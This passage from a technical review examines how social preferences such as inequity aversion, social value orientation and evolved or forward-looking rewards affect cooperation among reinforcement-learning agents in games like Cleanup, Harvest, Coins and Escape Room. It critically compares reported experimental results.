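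Wang and colleagues argue that evolution improves credit assignment by turning a long-term consequence for the group into an immediate reward for the individual. But the evolved reward also changes which policies are worthwhile for the agent. Wang and colleagues did not delay this reward, or remove it after the agents had learned to cooperate, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from easier learning.

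The reward networks also evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest networks combined two terms with large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest agents needed a more complex preference to keep others from over-exploiting the apples.

More recent work ties an agent's preference to the partner it is playing. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of artificial genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they had in common, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of w = h/(1 + h). In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, cooperation is the better choice when

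h × b > c

Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule. When the 64 agents in a population could recognise one another, they learned to cooperate with the partners for which the rule held. Such preferences don't divide a population into fixed teams, since one agent can cooperate with two others that defect against each other. When agents could not recognise their partners, they cooperated more if most of their connections were to relatives. All the games lasted a single move, so the experiments tested incentives, not the difficulty of learning a long cooperative policy.

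Evolution can also keep different preferences in the same population. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulated prey and predators whose reward functions evolved, and two lineages of prey coexisted. One relied mainly on staying in groups for protection, and the other on fleeing from predators. Unlike cleaning a river for others, joining a group can protect the animal that does it, so a preference for company can spread even when agents aren't grouped in any special way.

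### Learning from varied partners

McKee and colleagues described the policies from mixed populations as more general, but they tested them only with agents from the same population. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Udari Madhushani and colleagues tested agents with partners from outside their population. They trained a small population with targets ranging from −15°, which is mildly competitive, to 75° or 90°, using the cosine-and-sine version of SVO. They then froze those agents and trained a new, selfish agent alongside them. They trained a second selfish agent with frozen partners that were also selfish.

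Both new agents had the same objective, so any difference between them had to come from their partners. This makes the design better for studying learnability than one that changes preferences and partners together.

Three of the games were multi-step versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players walk around collecting green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one hits the other with a beam, the mix of tokens each is carrying determines their payoffs. The fourth game was a version of Externality Mushrooms. Madhushani and colleagues tested the agents with unfamiliar partners, including unconditional cooperators and defectors and, in the two-player games, others that copied the agent's last move. A score of 1 would mean earning the most of all the agents tested with every kind of partner, and 0 the least:

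| Game | Trained with mixed-SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Training with mixed partners gave a small advantage in the Stag Hunt and almost none in the mushroom game, and it lowered the score in the other two games. Even the Stag Hunt result is weak evidence of better performance, because there were only three training runs and these scores have no error ranges.

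The change in behaviour was clearer. Selfish partners in the Stag Hunt all learned to defect, so an agent trained with them also learned to always defect. The mixed population contained both cooperators and defectors, and an agent trained with it learned to cooperate with the cooperators and mostly defect against the defectors.

Variety of this kind doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a cooperator, defecting earned 5 and cooperating earned 3. Against a defector, defecting earned 1 and cooperating earned 0. The mixed partners differed in how often they cooperated, but none responded to what the learner did. Always defecting was therefore the best reply to all of them, and the learner was unprepared for test partners that would reciprocate cooperation.

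In the mushroom game, variety in the partners' skill mattered more than variety in their preferences. Adding copies of the partners from earlier in training raised the score to 0.764 with mixed-SVO partners and 0.846 with selfish ones.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), had already produced partners that respond to other agents' behavior. In each episode, Baker changed how much reward the agents shared and gave each agent only a noisy reading of these relationships. An agent that couldn't be sure whether its partner was a friend had to judge by what the partner did.

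Baker trained pairs of agents this way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then tested them with no shared reward. They cooperated with each other and defected more against an agent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained only on selfish rewards always defected. Uncertainty mattered, since reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared reward equally and every agent knew exactly who its teammates were. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* notes that Baker's method also produced cooperation in Cleanup.

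The agents' rewards were selfish during the test, so their cooperation came from what they had learned earlier. But Baker didn't train the agents further on selfish rewards, so the result doesn't show whether selfish learners would have kept cooperating.

*Role Play* (2024) produces varied behavior with a single policy. The policy takes a role based on SVO as an input, and a separate network estimates the other agents' roles so that the policy can adapt to new partners.

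In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got selfish agents to cooperate by training them with varied partners rather than giving them social preferences. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In half of its episodes, an agent played another learner. In the other half, it played a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent could see the history of the episode but was not told which kind of partner it had.

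These agents learned to cooperate with one another, but they defected if they trained only with other learners or were told who their partner was. Either change removed the need to work out a partner's strategy during play.

Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation through further experiments. An agent trained against many fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and adjust to it within an episode. That made it exploitable, because a second agent could learn to make cooperation the first agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward for itself. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative.

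This explanation builds on *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), which trained agents to account for how their partners learn. Some of those agents observed their partners over many episodes, while others learned in the ordinary way. Weis and colleagues instead used a varied pool of partners and agents that adapt within an episode. The berry agents of Köster and colleagues did not adapt in this way. When the mix of tastes in the group changed between episodes, they failed to switch to the colour that suited the current group.

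Weis and colleagues kept the payoffs and the agents' selfish objective the same with and without the varied pool, so their result is good evidence that partners alone can change which outcome agents learn to reach. But cooperating took only one action in their game, so agents never had to discover a long sequence of unrewarded moves like cleaning a river. Meulemans and colleagues used their more elaborate method to get agents to cooperate in a game that required coordination over many steps.

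## Agents with unequal rewards: when equality is the wrong target

In most of the experiments so far, an apple gave the same reward to whichever agent ate it, so a gap between two agents' rewards usually meant that they had behaved differently. This is no longer true if one agent earns more than another for the same behaviour. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026), Demir, Aydın and colleagues tested inequity aversion and SVO in such games and found that both could push agents towards defection.

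They call a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if two agents get different returns from mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting a cooperator or being exploited, and each agent still faces a dilemma. The same agent doesn't have to be ahead in every outcome. In one of their examples, a matrix game from psychology, one player's payoffs are three times the other's, so that player gets 12 to the other's 4 when both cooperate, but −6 to the other's −2 when both defect.

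### Two prisoners

Demir and colleagues explain the problem using an example of two prisoners whose rewards are their years in prison, counted as negative numbers. The second prisoner always gets five extra years because of an earlier conviction.

| First prisoner, second prisoner | Rewards | Gap | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
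| Defect, cooperate | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If the second prisoner defects while its partner cooperates, it still serves two years more than its partner. Anyone who judged cooperation by comparing raw rewards would therefore mistake the defector for the more cooperative agent.

Inequity aversion makes this worse. The second prisoner is always behind, so it feels only envy. Whatever its partner does, defecting saves it one year and narrows the gap between their sentences by three, so envy raises its gain from defecting to 1 + 3α, up from 1. In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, envy never made exploiting a cooperator more attractive. The first prisoner is always ahead, so it feels only guilt. Defecting saves it one year but widens the gap by three, so guilt lowers its gain to 1 − 3β. Once β exceeds 1/3, the first prisoner always cooperates and the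 second always defects. Compared with mutual cooperation, this narrows the gap from five years to two but raises their combined sentence from seven years to eight.

The remedy is to place each reward within the agent's own range before comparing it with anyone else's:

(reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

As the last column of the table shows, the exploiter now scores 1 and its victim 0, and neither prisoner receives a penalty when both cooperate. Only the penalty uses the rescaled numbers, so the agents still receive their actual sentences as rewards.

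Rescaling removes the wrong incentive, but the dilemma remains. Mutual defection is still stable because the prisoners are also equal, at 0.33 each, when both defect. Mutual cooperation is stable only if β exceeds 1. Rescaling triples this threshold because it shrinks the gap between exploiter and victim from three years to 1 on the new scale.

### Three changes to the preference

In a multi-step game, Demir and colleagues apply the same formula to each agent's reward trace, using the lowest and highest values that the agent's own trace has reached so far. This also removes an ambiguity in SVO, because rescaled traces are never negative. Without rescaling, the reward angle is negative both when an agent gains while the others lose, which is selfish, and when it loses while the others gain, which is altruistic.

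The paper also gives each agent a multiplier, φ, on the strength of its preference. The designer should set φ higher for agents whose actions affect the others more. The paper compares this to progressive taxation, in which people with higher incomes pay higher rates.

The last change removes the original methods' assumption that every agent can access all the others' traces at every step. Instead, an agent learns the current rescaled traces of only the agents it can see. For each agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. This requires less information, but agents must still report these values truthfully, and self-interested agents with different owners might not.

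### Four unequal games

Demir and colleagues built two versions of Coins and two of Harvest. Coins is the two-player game in which taking the partner's coin reduces the partner's reward. Their Harvest has ten agents and a beam that removes its target for 25 steps.

| Game | How the agents differ |
|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One agent gets 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when its partner takes one of its coins. The other gets 0.5 and loses 1. |
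| Coins, unequal effects | When one of the agents takes its partner's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five agents get 1.5 per apple and five get 0.5. |
| Harvest, unequal effects | Five agents have a wider beam. |

Independent deep Q-networks trained on each game for 5 million steps. The researchers compared selfish agents with agents that had inequity aversion or SVO, each in its ordinary or revised form. The extended version of *Fairness over Equality* reports results averaged over ten runs and uses Schelling diagrams to check that defection was tempting for both types of agent.

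In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents took whatever coins they could reach, and their average return fell to zero, as expected from the payoffs. If one coin of each colour appears and each agent is equally likely to reach either, the high earner on average gains 1.5 from coins and loses 1.5 to its partner's thefts, while the low earner gains and loses 0.5.

Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though it worked less well for the high earner. With the revised version, both agents took only their own coins. Ordinary SVO did only slightly better than selfish learning, while revised SVO raised returns and led agents to take mostly their own coins. But SVO had also done worse than inequity aversion in the symmetric game, so unequal rewards were not its only problem.

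Cooperation also appeared sooner with the revised preferences. Demir and colleagues show this in learning curves and describe it as "faster", or "much faster" for inequity aversion in Coins with unequal effects, but they don't say how many steps the revisions saved.

Their measure of cooperation in Coins, the share of coins that agents take in their own colour, is a poor guide to the group's total when rewards are unequal. If the high earner takes a low earner's coin, the pair gains 1.5 and loses 1, for a total of 0.5, the same as if the low earner had picked it up. But a theft by the low earner leaves the pair 4 worse off. Stopping the high earner's thefts therefore makes the outcome fairer without increasing the total.

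### Low earners in Harvest

The ordinary preferences failed more visibly in Harvest with unequal rewards. Low earners with inequity aversion stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for earning less than others.

Demir and colleagues used a heavy envy penalty, setting α to 3 with a trace that kept about 89 per cent of its value at each step. If all ten agents ate apples at the same rate, a low earner's penalty would be about 30 times the reward from its own apples, even though no agent had behaved worse than another.

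Yet the penalty gave low earners no incentive to stand still. Eating one more apple would have given a low earner a reward of 0.5 and reduced its later envy by about 7 after discounting. A more likely explanation is that the penalty varied mostly with what the five high earners did, which made it hard for a low earner to learn the effect of its own actions. If so, the preference made it harder to learn even to eat apples, which selfish agents learn easily. In Cleanup, by contrast, guilt made learning easier.

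SVO had a different effect. The agents had a target of 45°, which represents equal rewards. If all ten ate the same number of apples, a low earner would be at about 65° and a high earner at about 32°, so neither type would reach its target under full cooperation. The two types hit other agents about equally often, but high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low earners deliberately aimed at them. Hitting a high earner brought the low earner closer to 45°, because a removed agent's trace falls to about 6 per cent of its value in 25 steps.

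With the revised SVO, high earners no longer spent more time out of the game than low earners, and the apples lasted longer. Low earners with the revised inequity aversion kept harvesting, and both types fired less.

When the agents differed only in their beams, ordinary inequity aversion raised returns and reduced conflict compared with selfish learning, but it widened the differences between the two types of agent. The revised version removed those differences. In Coins with unequal effects, the agent with the special power did worse than its partner when both were selfish. Its thefts made coins of its own colour appear, and its partner then took most of them. Both preferences helped in this game too, and their revised versions helped more.

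### Which change did the work

Demir and colleagues always introduced the three changes together, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. Some details narrow it down.

Local feedback cannot explain the improvement in Coins, because each agent sees the whole grid. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the targeted firing stopped even though the low earners' SVO multiplier was 1, which left their preference no stronger than before. Rescaling is the most likely reason, although the high earners' multiplier of 1.5 and the use of local information could also have contributed. Rescaling probably mattered less where only the beams differed. Demir and colleagues found no clear difference there between the two types' reward ranges, so there was little built-in gap to correct.

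The multipliers are harder to interpret. For inequity aversion, they ranged from 4 to 13.5, but part of that increase may only restore strength the penalty lost through rescaling, just as β had to triple in the prisoners' game. The values also do not always follow the principle of asking more from agents with more influence. In Coins with unequal effects, the agent that could change which coins appeared had a multiplier of 8, while its ordinary partner had 13.5.

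Demir and colleagues chose these multipliers by hand for each game and type of agent, whereas the ordinary preferences had the same strength for every agent. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra tuning. One could check by testing individual multipliers and rescaling separately. Local feedback also needs its own test. The researchers conclude that it matches global information, but the agents with global information also lacked individual multipliers and rescaling.

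The reward ranges don't have to be known in advance, because each agent's lowest and highest traces come from its own experience. Demir and colleagues report that the ranges settled early in training. But the ranges show what an agent has achieved so far, which may be well below what it could achieve. An agent that has only ever eaten a few apples has a low maximum, so a poor harvest counts as a good result for it. The ranges also depend on how others behave. In Coins with unequal effects, the agent with the special power had the wider range even though coins were worth the same to both agents, which the researchers attribute to the defection it provoked in its partner. Outside a designed game, it would be hard to tell whether a low maximum reflected an agent's abilities, its opportunities or its failure to learn.

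### Unequal payoffs among people

People also tend to cooperate less when payoffs are unequal. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007) had 27 pairs of students play 40 rounds each. Players cooperated 59 per cent of the time when both had high payoffs and 70 per cent when both had payoffs two-thirds as large. When one player had the high payoffs and the other the low ones, they cooperated only 39 per cent of the time.

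In the unequal game, mutual cooperation gave the high earner a payoff of 12 per round and the low earner 8. They could have averaged 9 each if the high earner had always cooperated and the low earner had defected every fourth round, but this would have lowered their joint payoff from 20 to 18. No pair found this pattern, though one pair took turns exploiting each other and averaged 9 and 6. Low earners broke off mutual cooperation nine times and high earners only twice, but this is weak evidence of a difference because there were only nine unequal pairs.

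Sheposh and Gallo (1973), in *Asymmetry of Payoff Structure and Cooperative Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had found a clearer difference, with low earners cooperating 25 per cent of the time and high earners 37 per cent, according to Beckenkamp and colleagues. Sheposh and Gallo concluded that players cared more about not being surpassed than about maximising their own payoffs. This motive is close to the one α represents, so the low-earning agents that attacked high earners in Harvest have a human counterpart.

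Low earners are not always the less cooperative players. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Social Distance and Asymmetric Reward and Punishment*, found that unequal rewards lowered cooperation from 86 to 66 per cent, with no significant difference between advantaged and disadvantaged players. Demir and colleagues cite an experiment in which high earners cooperated less than low earners.

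Rescaling would not equalise the rewards for mutual cooperation in the game that Zhang and colleagues used. Mutual cooperation gave one player 6 and the other 3, while all the other payoffs were the same for both and ranged from −5 to 10. When each player's payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation is worth 0.73 to one and 0.53 to the other, so agents with inequity aversion would still be penalised for it. Rescaling removes the built-in gap completely only when one agent's payoffs are a shifted or stretched copy of the other's. That condition held for the two prisoners and for the payoffs in both games with unequal rewards.

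Ignoring inequality can also be a mistake. In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, villagers in Colombia and Thailand contributed to a shared water supply, and those upstream took more than an equal share. Unequal benefits in one round led to lower contributions in the next, which made the distribution more unequal. Janssen and Rollins (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, report that the groups that did best in such experiments were also more equal. Upstream players have a built-in advantage, but they still choose how much water to take. If they had always taken too much, their maximum would be high, so rescaling could make their usual excess look normal.

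*Social dilemmas among unequals* uses a mathematical model to show that when some people's contributions are more productive than others', cooperation can require some inequality in what they start with, although extreme inequality prevents cooperation. In the paper's experiment, total welfare was highest when the more productive people started with more, and cooperation quickly broke down when they started with less.

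## Comparing expected futures instead of past rewards

Reward traces count only past rewards, so after an agent eats in Cleanup, guilt penalises it for being ahead of a cleaner, even if the cleaner will soon catch up. Two 2026 papers try to correct this by accounting for agents' expected future rewards.

The error can be large. Suppose two agents swap roles every 100 steps in Cleanup, one eating at a steady rate while the other cleans, so that they earn the same in the long run. With the settings used earlier to illustrate guilt, a trace keeps about 0.965 of its value per step. The eater's trace is the higher one from the 19th step of its shift, and by the end the gap is 94 per cent of what it would be if that agent never cleaned. Over the whole shift, its total penalty is about 55 per cent of a permanent free-rider's. Shorter shifts would reduce the penalty, but the agents would spend more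 time walking between the river and the orchard.

### Outcomes and forecasts

Hughes and colleagues named as a limitation of their method that their agents "use outcomes rather than predictions", which causes trouble when rewards depend heavily on chance. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) had demonstrated the problem in a version of Pong where a player gains 1 by scoring and its opponent loses 2, so the pair does best if neither tries to score.

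One study compared two agents that switch between a cooperative and a selfish policy. The first judged its partner by outcomes, cooperating as long as its own total reward stayed above a threshold. The second forecast how much its partner stood to gain from each uncooperative move and retaliated once the total was large enough.

In the ordinary game, the two agents protected themselves about equally well against a defector. The outcome-based agent earned 4.6 less than a second defector would have, and the forecast-based agent earned 5.2 less. The researchers then replaced the certain loss of 2 with a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same, but an agent that has conceded six points still has a 53 per cent chance of having lost nothing. In games of 1,000 steps, the outcome-based agent's shortfall rose to 12.2, while the forecast-based agent's was 3.1. The outcome-based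 agent's partners now did better by defecting.

Forecasts introduced their own errors. Two forecast-based agents earned less together than two outcome-based ones in both versions of the game. The method also needs precise estimates of future reward, which can be hard or impossible to obtain when agents see only part of the game.

### A preference over future returns

Wei and colleagues apply a social preference to future returns. Their paper appeared online in July 2026 but uses the template of a 2022 conference, so the experiments may be several years old. For two agents, the utility is

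U = ((1 − w) Rᵢ^ρ + w Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the agents' discounted returns from the current step onwards, w is the prosocial weight and ρ controls the concern for fairness. (They write 1 − w as α.) At ρ = 1, this is an ordinary prosocial weight. As ρ falls, the agent values unequal returns less. For Cleanup, they chose w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, which give these values:

| Own return, partner's return | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 |
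|---|---|---|
| 20, 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 15, 5 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5, 15 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 0, 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

With the prosocial weight alone, an agent would prefer to give everything away. At ρ = 0.2, both extremes are bad, so each agent has an incentive to do some of the cleaning and some of the eating.

The agents can use this formula without predicting the future because they learn from episodes they have already played. For a given step, the algorithm adds up what each agent earned afterward, applies the formula to these totals, and uses the resulting utility in place of the agent's own return.

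The method looks forward from each step, but it still compares outcomes rather than expected returns, so luck matters. Suppose one agent will get 20 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to get the 20. Both expect 10, and the utility of those expected returns is 10. But the utility of the actual outcome is either 0.05 or 3.4, which averages about 1.7.

### Who cleans the river

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup for 50,000 episodes, with ten runs per method. In the harder version, the cleaning beam failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode on average.

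| Agents' objective | Runs with two cleaners, unreliable beam | Runs with two cleaners, normal beam | Total reward per step, unreliable beam | Equality, unreliable beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Shared reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

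In nearly all the other runs, one agent cleaned and the other ate. The agents with the new preference did not learn fastest, but their reward was still rising when training ended. Wei and colleagues say the partner's reward can slow learning by adding noise, a problem that also affects fully shared rewards.

The shared-reward agents are the most informative comparison. Their objective was the group's total reward, yet they earned 42 per cent less of it than the agents with the new preference, so incentives can't explain the difference. The shared-reward pairs spent almost as much time cleaning, 28 per cent compared with 30 per cent, but one agent in each pair did all the work. This division of labour was worse for both agents by their own standard, and the concern for fairness steered the other pairs away from it.

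The comparison with inequity aversion is harder to interpret. If chance were the main problem for agents that compare past rewards, a reliable beam should have helped them a lot, but the number of runs with two cleaners rose only from two to three. The new preference also differs from inequity aversion in two ways. It depends on expected future rewards, and it gives weight to the partner's reward for its own sake. Wei and colleagues did not test a version that applied the same formula to past rewards.

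Another of their experiments, which kept w at 0.7 and lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2, helps separate the two. The amount of cleaning did not change significantly, but the agents shared the work and the apples more equally. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, so applying it to future returns is the same as adding the weighted rewards step by step, and the forward view makes no difference. The forward view therefore seems to have affected how the pair divided the cleaning more than how much they did.

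In Commons Harvest, pairs with the new preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for shared reward, 0.49 for selfish learning and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Under the other methods, rewards peaked quickly and then declined as the agents learned to deplete the apples. Agents with the new preference improved slowly to about the same peak level and stayed there. But Wei and colleagues trained every method here with the same single random seed, so the small gap between inequity aversion and selfish learning could easily be chance. They also describe a search for good values of w and ρ but do not report the envy and guilt weights of their inequity-averse agents, which may have done badly because those weights were poorly chosen.

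### Estimating another agent's reward from one's own

All the preferences discussed so far require agents to know one another's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues (October 2026) point out that people can usually see what others do and what happens to them, but not how rewarding they find it. Their agents therefore see one another's observations and actions during training, but only their own rewards.

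Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next, then applies the model to the other agents' experience. If eating an apple has always given it a reward of 1, it predicts a reward of 1 for any agent it sees eating one. An agent that spends all its time cleaning might forget the reward for eating apples, so each agent stores experiences in which it was rewarded and keeps training the model on them. The social preference takes effect only after 20,000 steps, when the model has had time to learn.

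A similar idea appeared earlier in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), where an agent imagines switching places with another and uses its own past experience to estimate how good that position would be. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also aims for cooperation without changing agents' rewards, but has an agent model its opponent's behaviour.

Mohamed and colleagues turn the estimates into reward traces and put these into the usual preferences. To correct the backward view, they can add a look-ahead:

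xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) × γVᵢ(oⱼ′)

Here eᵢⱼ is agent i's estimate of agent j's trace, oⱼ′ is agent j's next observation, and Vᵢ is agent i's own critic, which estimates the future reward agent i would expect in agent j's position. The fraction puts the two terms on the same scale. An agent that earns a steady reward of g per step has a trace of g/(1 − γλ) and a value of g/(1 − γ), so after scaling, its past and future count about equally.

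A cleaner can now get credit for apples it has not yet eaten. But the eater can expect future rewards too, and adding the same amount to both scores would leave the gap between them unchanged. If the eater adds the look-ahead to its own score as well, as the equation implies, its guilt falls only where the critic assigns a higher value to the cleaner's position than to the eater's. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their explanations directly.

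### In the reward or in the policy update

A preference can alter either the reward or the policy update. If it alters the reward, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues, the agent learns to avoid whatever lowers the altered reward.

If the social preference enters the policy update, the agent applies its critic to the other agents' experience and scores each step by how much better it went than the critic predicted. It adds the average of these scores to the score for its own action at the same step. An action becomes more likely if the other agents' prospects tend to improve when the agent takes it. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) had already combined an agent's own score with its neighbours' in this way.

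Mohamed and colleagues describe the second method as a rule for assigning credit, because the agent does not maximise any fixed social objective. The method still changes what the agent ends up doing, so it isn't a neutral aid to learning like the potential-based shaping described earlier.

They tested both methods with inequity aversion, the cosine-and-sine form of SVO, and pure benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average trace to the agent's reward. They also trained agents that read the others' true rewards. They tuned each method on three random seeds, then trained the chosen settings from scratch on eight new ones. The table shows the settings chosen for the highest collective return, with five agents in the first two games and seven in the third:

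| Preference | Escape Room: total | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimates in reward | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
| Benevolence, estimates in policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
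| Inequity aversion, estimates in reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in policy update | 0.0 | 590 | 40 | 212 | 27 |

Inequity aversion worked much better in the reward than in the policy update. In the reward, being ahead reduces an agent's return, so the agent learns to avoid it. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the scores of those behind it, which gives the agent no incentive to close the gap. Benevolence was more dependable in the policy update. The compared agents also differ in the strength of their preferences and, in Escape Room, in their learning settings, so the differences in results do not come from placement alone.

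### Escape Room

In Escape Room, each agent chooses at every step to stay where it is, pull a lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least three of the five agents pull it on the same step, every agent at the door gets 10. The best total is 17, when three agents lose 1 each and two gain 10 each. Selfish agents learn not to pull the lever.

Guilt can change this. Suppose two agents pull the lever and a third stays put. The third is ahead of two of the four other agents by 1 each. With the guilt weight of 1 that the tuning selected, guilt subtracts 0.5 from its reward per step, or up to 2.5 over a five-step episode, whereas pulling subtracts 1. Guilt therefore gives an agent a reason to pull once others do, and untrained agents, which choose at random, pull often enough to trigger this effect.

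With benevolence, by contrast, the decisive pull is worthwhile at any weight above 0.2 if two agents are waiting at the door, because it raises the average reward of the puller's four companions by 5. The agents that used true rewards had a weight of 1 and reached the best total, while those with estimates in the reward had a weight of 0.1 and earned nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues attribute such failures to learning. Agents that never reach an open door never receive the reward for leaving, so they can't recognise it when another agent gets it. The look-ahead helped these agents start cooperating because the critic's estimates already distinguished good positions from bad ones. But by the calculation above, a weight of 0.1 is too small to make the decisive pull worthwhile even for an agent that estimates rewards perfectly. The failure in the table may therefore come from incentives as well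 as learning.

The policy-update method worked less well in larger groups, because it averages the scores of all the other agents, and each agent's action affects that average less as the group grows. With benevolence, the method reached 93 per cent of the best total in groups of five, 69 per cent in groups of ten and none of it in groups of twelve. Inequity aversion in the reward still reached the best total in groups of twelve.

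### More apples or fairer shares in Cleanup

In Cleanup, benevolence with true rewards produced the most apples among the settings in the table, but the poorest agent received nothing throughout training. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. Benevolence doesn't penalise this inequality, because it depends on the others' average and not on how they divide it.

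Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead collected 12 per cent fewer apples but shared them almost evenly. The poorest agent got 252, close to the average of 271, and every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which equals the average when everyone earns the same and falls steeply when anyone gets nothing. Nash welfare was 270 for the inequity-averse agents and 70 for the benevolent ones.

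The method that looks best therefore depends on the selection criterion. In groups of three, five and seven, selecting the setting with the best total always picked a true-reward agent, while selecting by Nash welfare always picked one that used estimates. Three tuning runs are also too few for a reliable choice. A true-reward SVO setting chosen for its Nash welfare later produced 1,710 apples, more than any setting in the table, but left one agent with nothing.

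Inequity aversion with true rewards did worse on both counts. A strong penalty on being ahead made these agents stop eating, so tuning selected a weak one. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards were the obstacle because they made the eater seem further ahead than it was. With five agents, the look-ahead doubled the return of the agents that used estimates. Without it, they would have produced fewer apples than the true-reward agents, so their lead came from the look-ahead, not the estimates. A fuller test would add the look-ahead to agents with true rewards, but the published comparison under a full view does not include this.

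Results from other group sizes complicate the explanation. In groups of three, agents with true rewards collected more apples than agents with estimates, 820 against 664. In groups of seven, agents with true rewards collected 345, while those with estimates collected 1,006 with the look-ahead and 1,069 without it, so the look-ahead can't explain their advantage. The estimates themselves are also an unlikely explanation, because their correlation with the true rewards is 0.98 to 0.99. Tuning, which was based on only three runs, selected a guilt weight of 0.1 for the agents with estimates and 0.03 for the others. The totals might be closer if both kinds of agent used the same weight and tuning included more runs.

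In another test, two of the five agents received a reward of 2 for each apple instead of 1. An agent that judges others by its own rewards can't detect this difference, so it treats equal numbers of apples as equal rewards, much as agents do when they rescale rewards to correct for built-in inequality. When inequity-averse agents judged others this way, the poorest agent received 224, compared with 117 when they had access to the true rewards. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others under every method, so even agents that could detect the difference did not act on it, possibly because their guilt weight was too low.

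### The collapse in Commons Harvest

Seven agents with inequity aversion and true rewards ended with an average collective return of −1,935 in Commons Harvest, a number that only fines can produce. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the fines to envy, because with true rewards each agent can see at every step who is ahead of it. In the 2018 experiments, a single envious agent among five greatly increased the number of apples eaten, whereas here all seven agents had the preference.

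The average does not represent a typical run. Its 95 per cent interval is ±4,576, and a group can earn at most a modest positive total from apples. With eight runs, this average and interval are possible only if one run ended near −15,500 and the other seven ended close to zero. Each hit lowers the group's total by 51, so the agents in the one very negative run must have hit one another about 300 times per episode. In the other seven runs, the agents collected almost nothing.

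Collecting almost nothing is therefore the usual failure, and it is worse than the 211 that selfish agents earned. With a weak enough preference, the agents would have behaved selfishly and earned about that much. Either the tuning included no setting that weak, or the chosen setting looked better in the three tuning runs than it was. The agents with estimates avoided the collapse partly because tuning gave them a weaker aversion to being behind. Their total of 271 was only slightly more than the selfish agents earned, and their poorest agent got almost nothing.

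Benevolence with estimates in the reward failed in the same way as inequity aversion. It averaged −1,604, with a similarly wide interval, which would fit seven runs near 390 and one extremely negative run.

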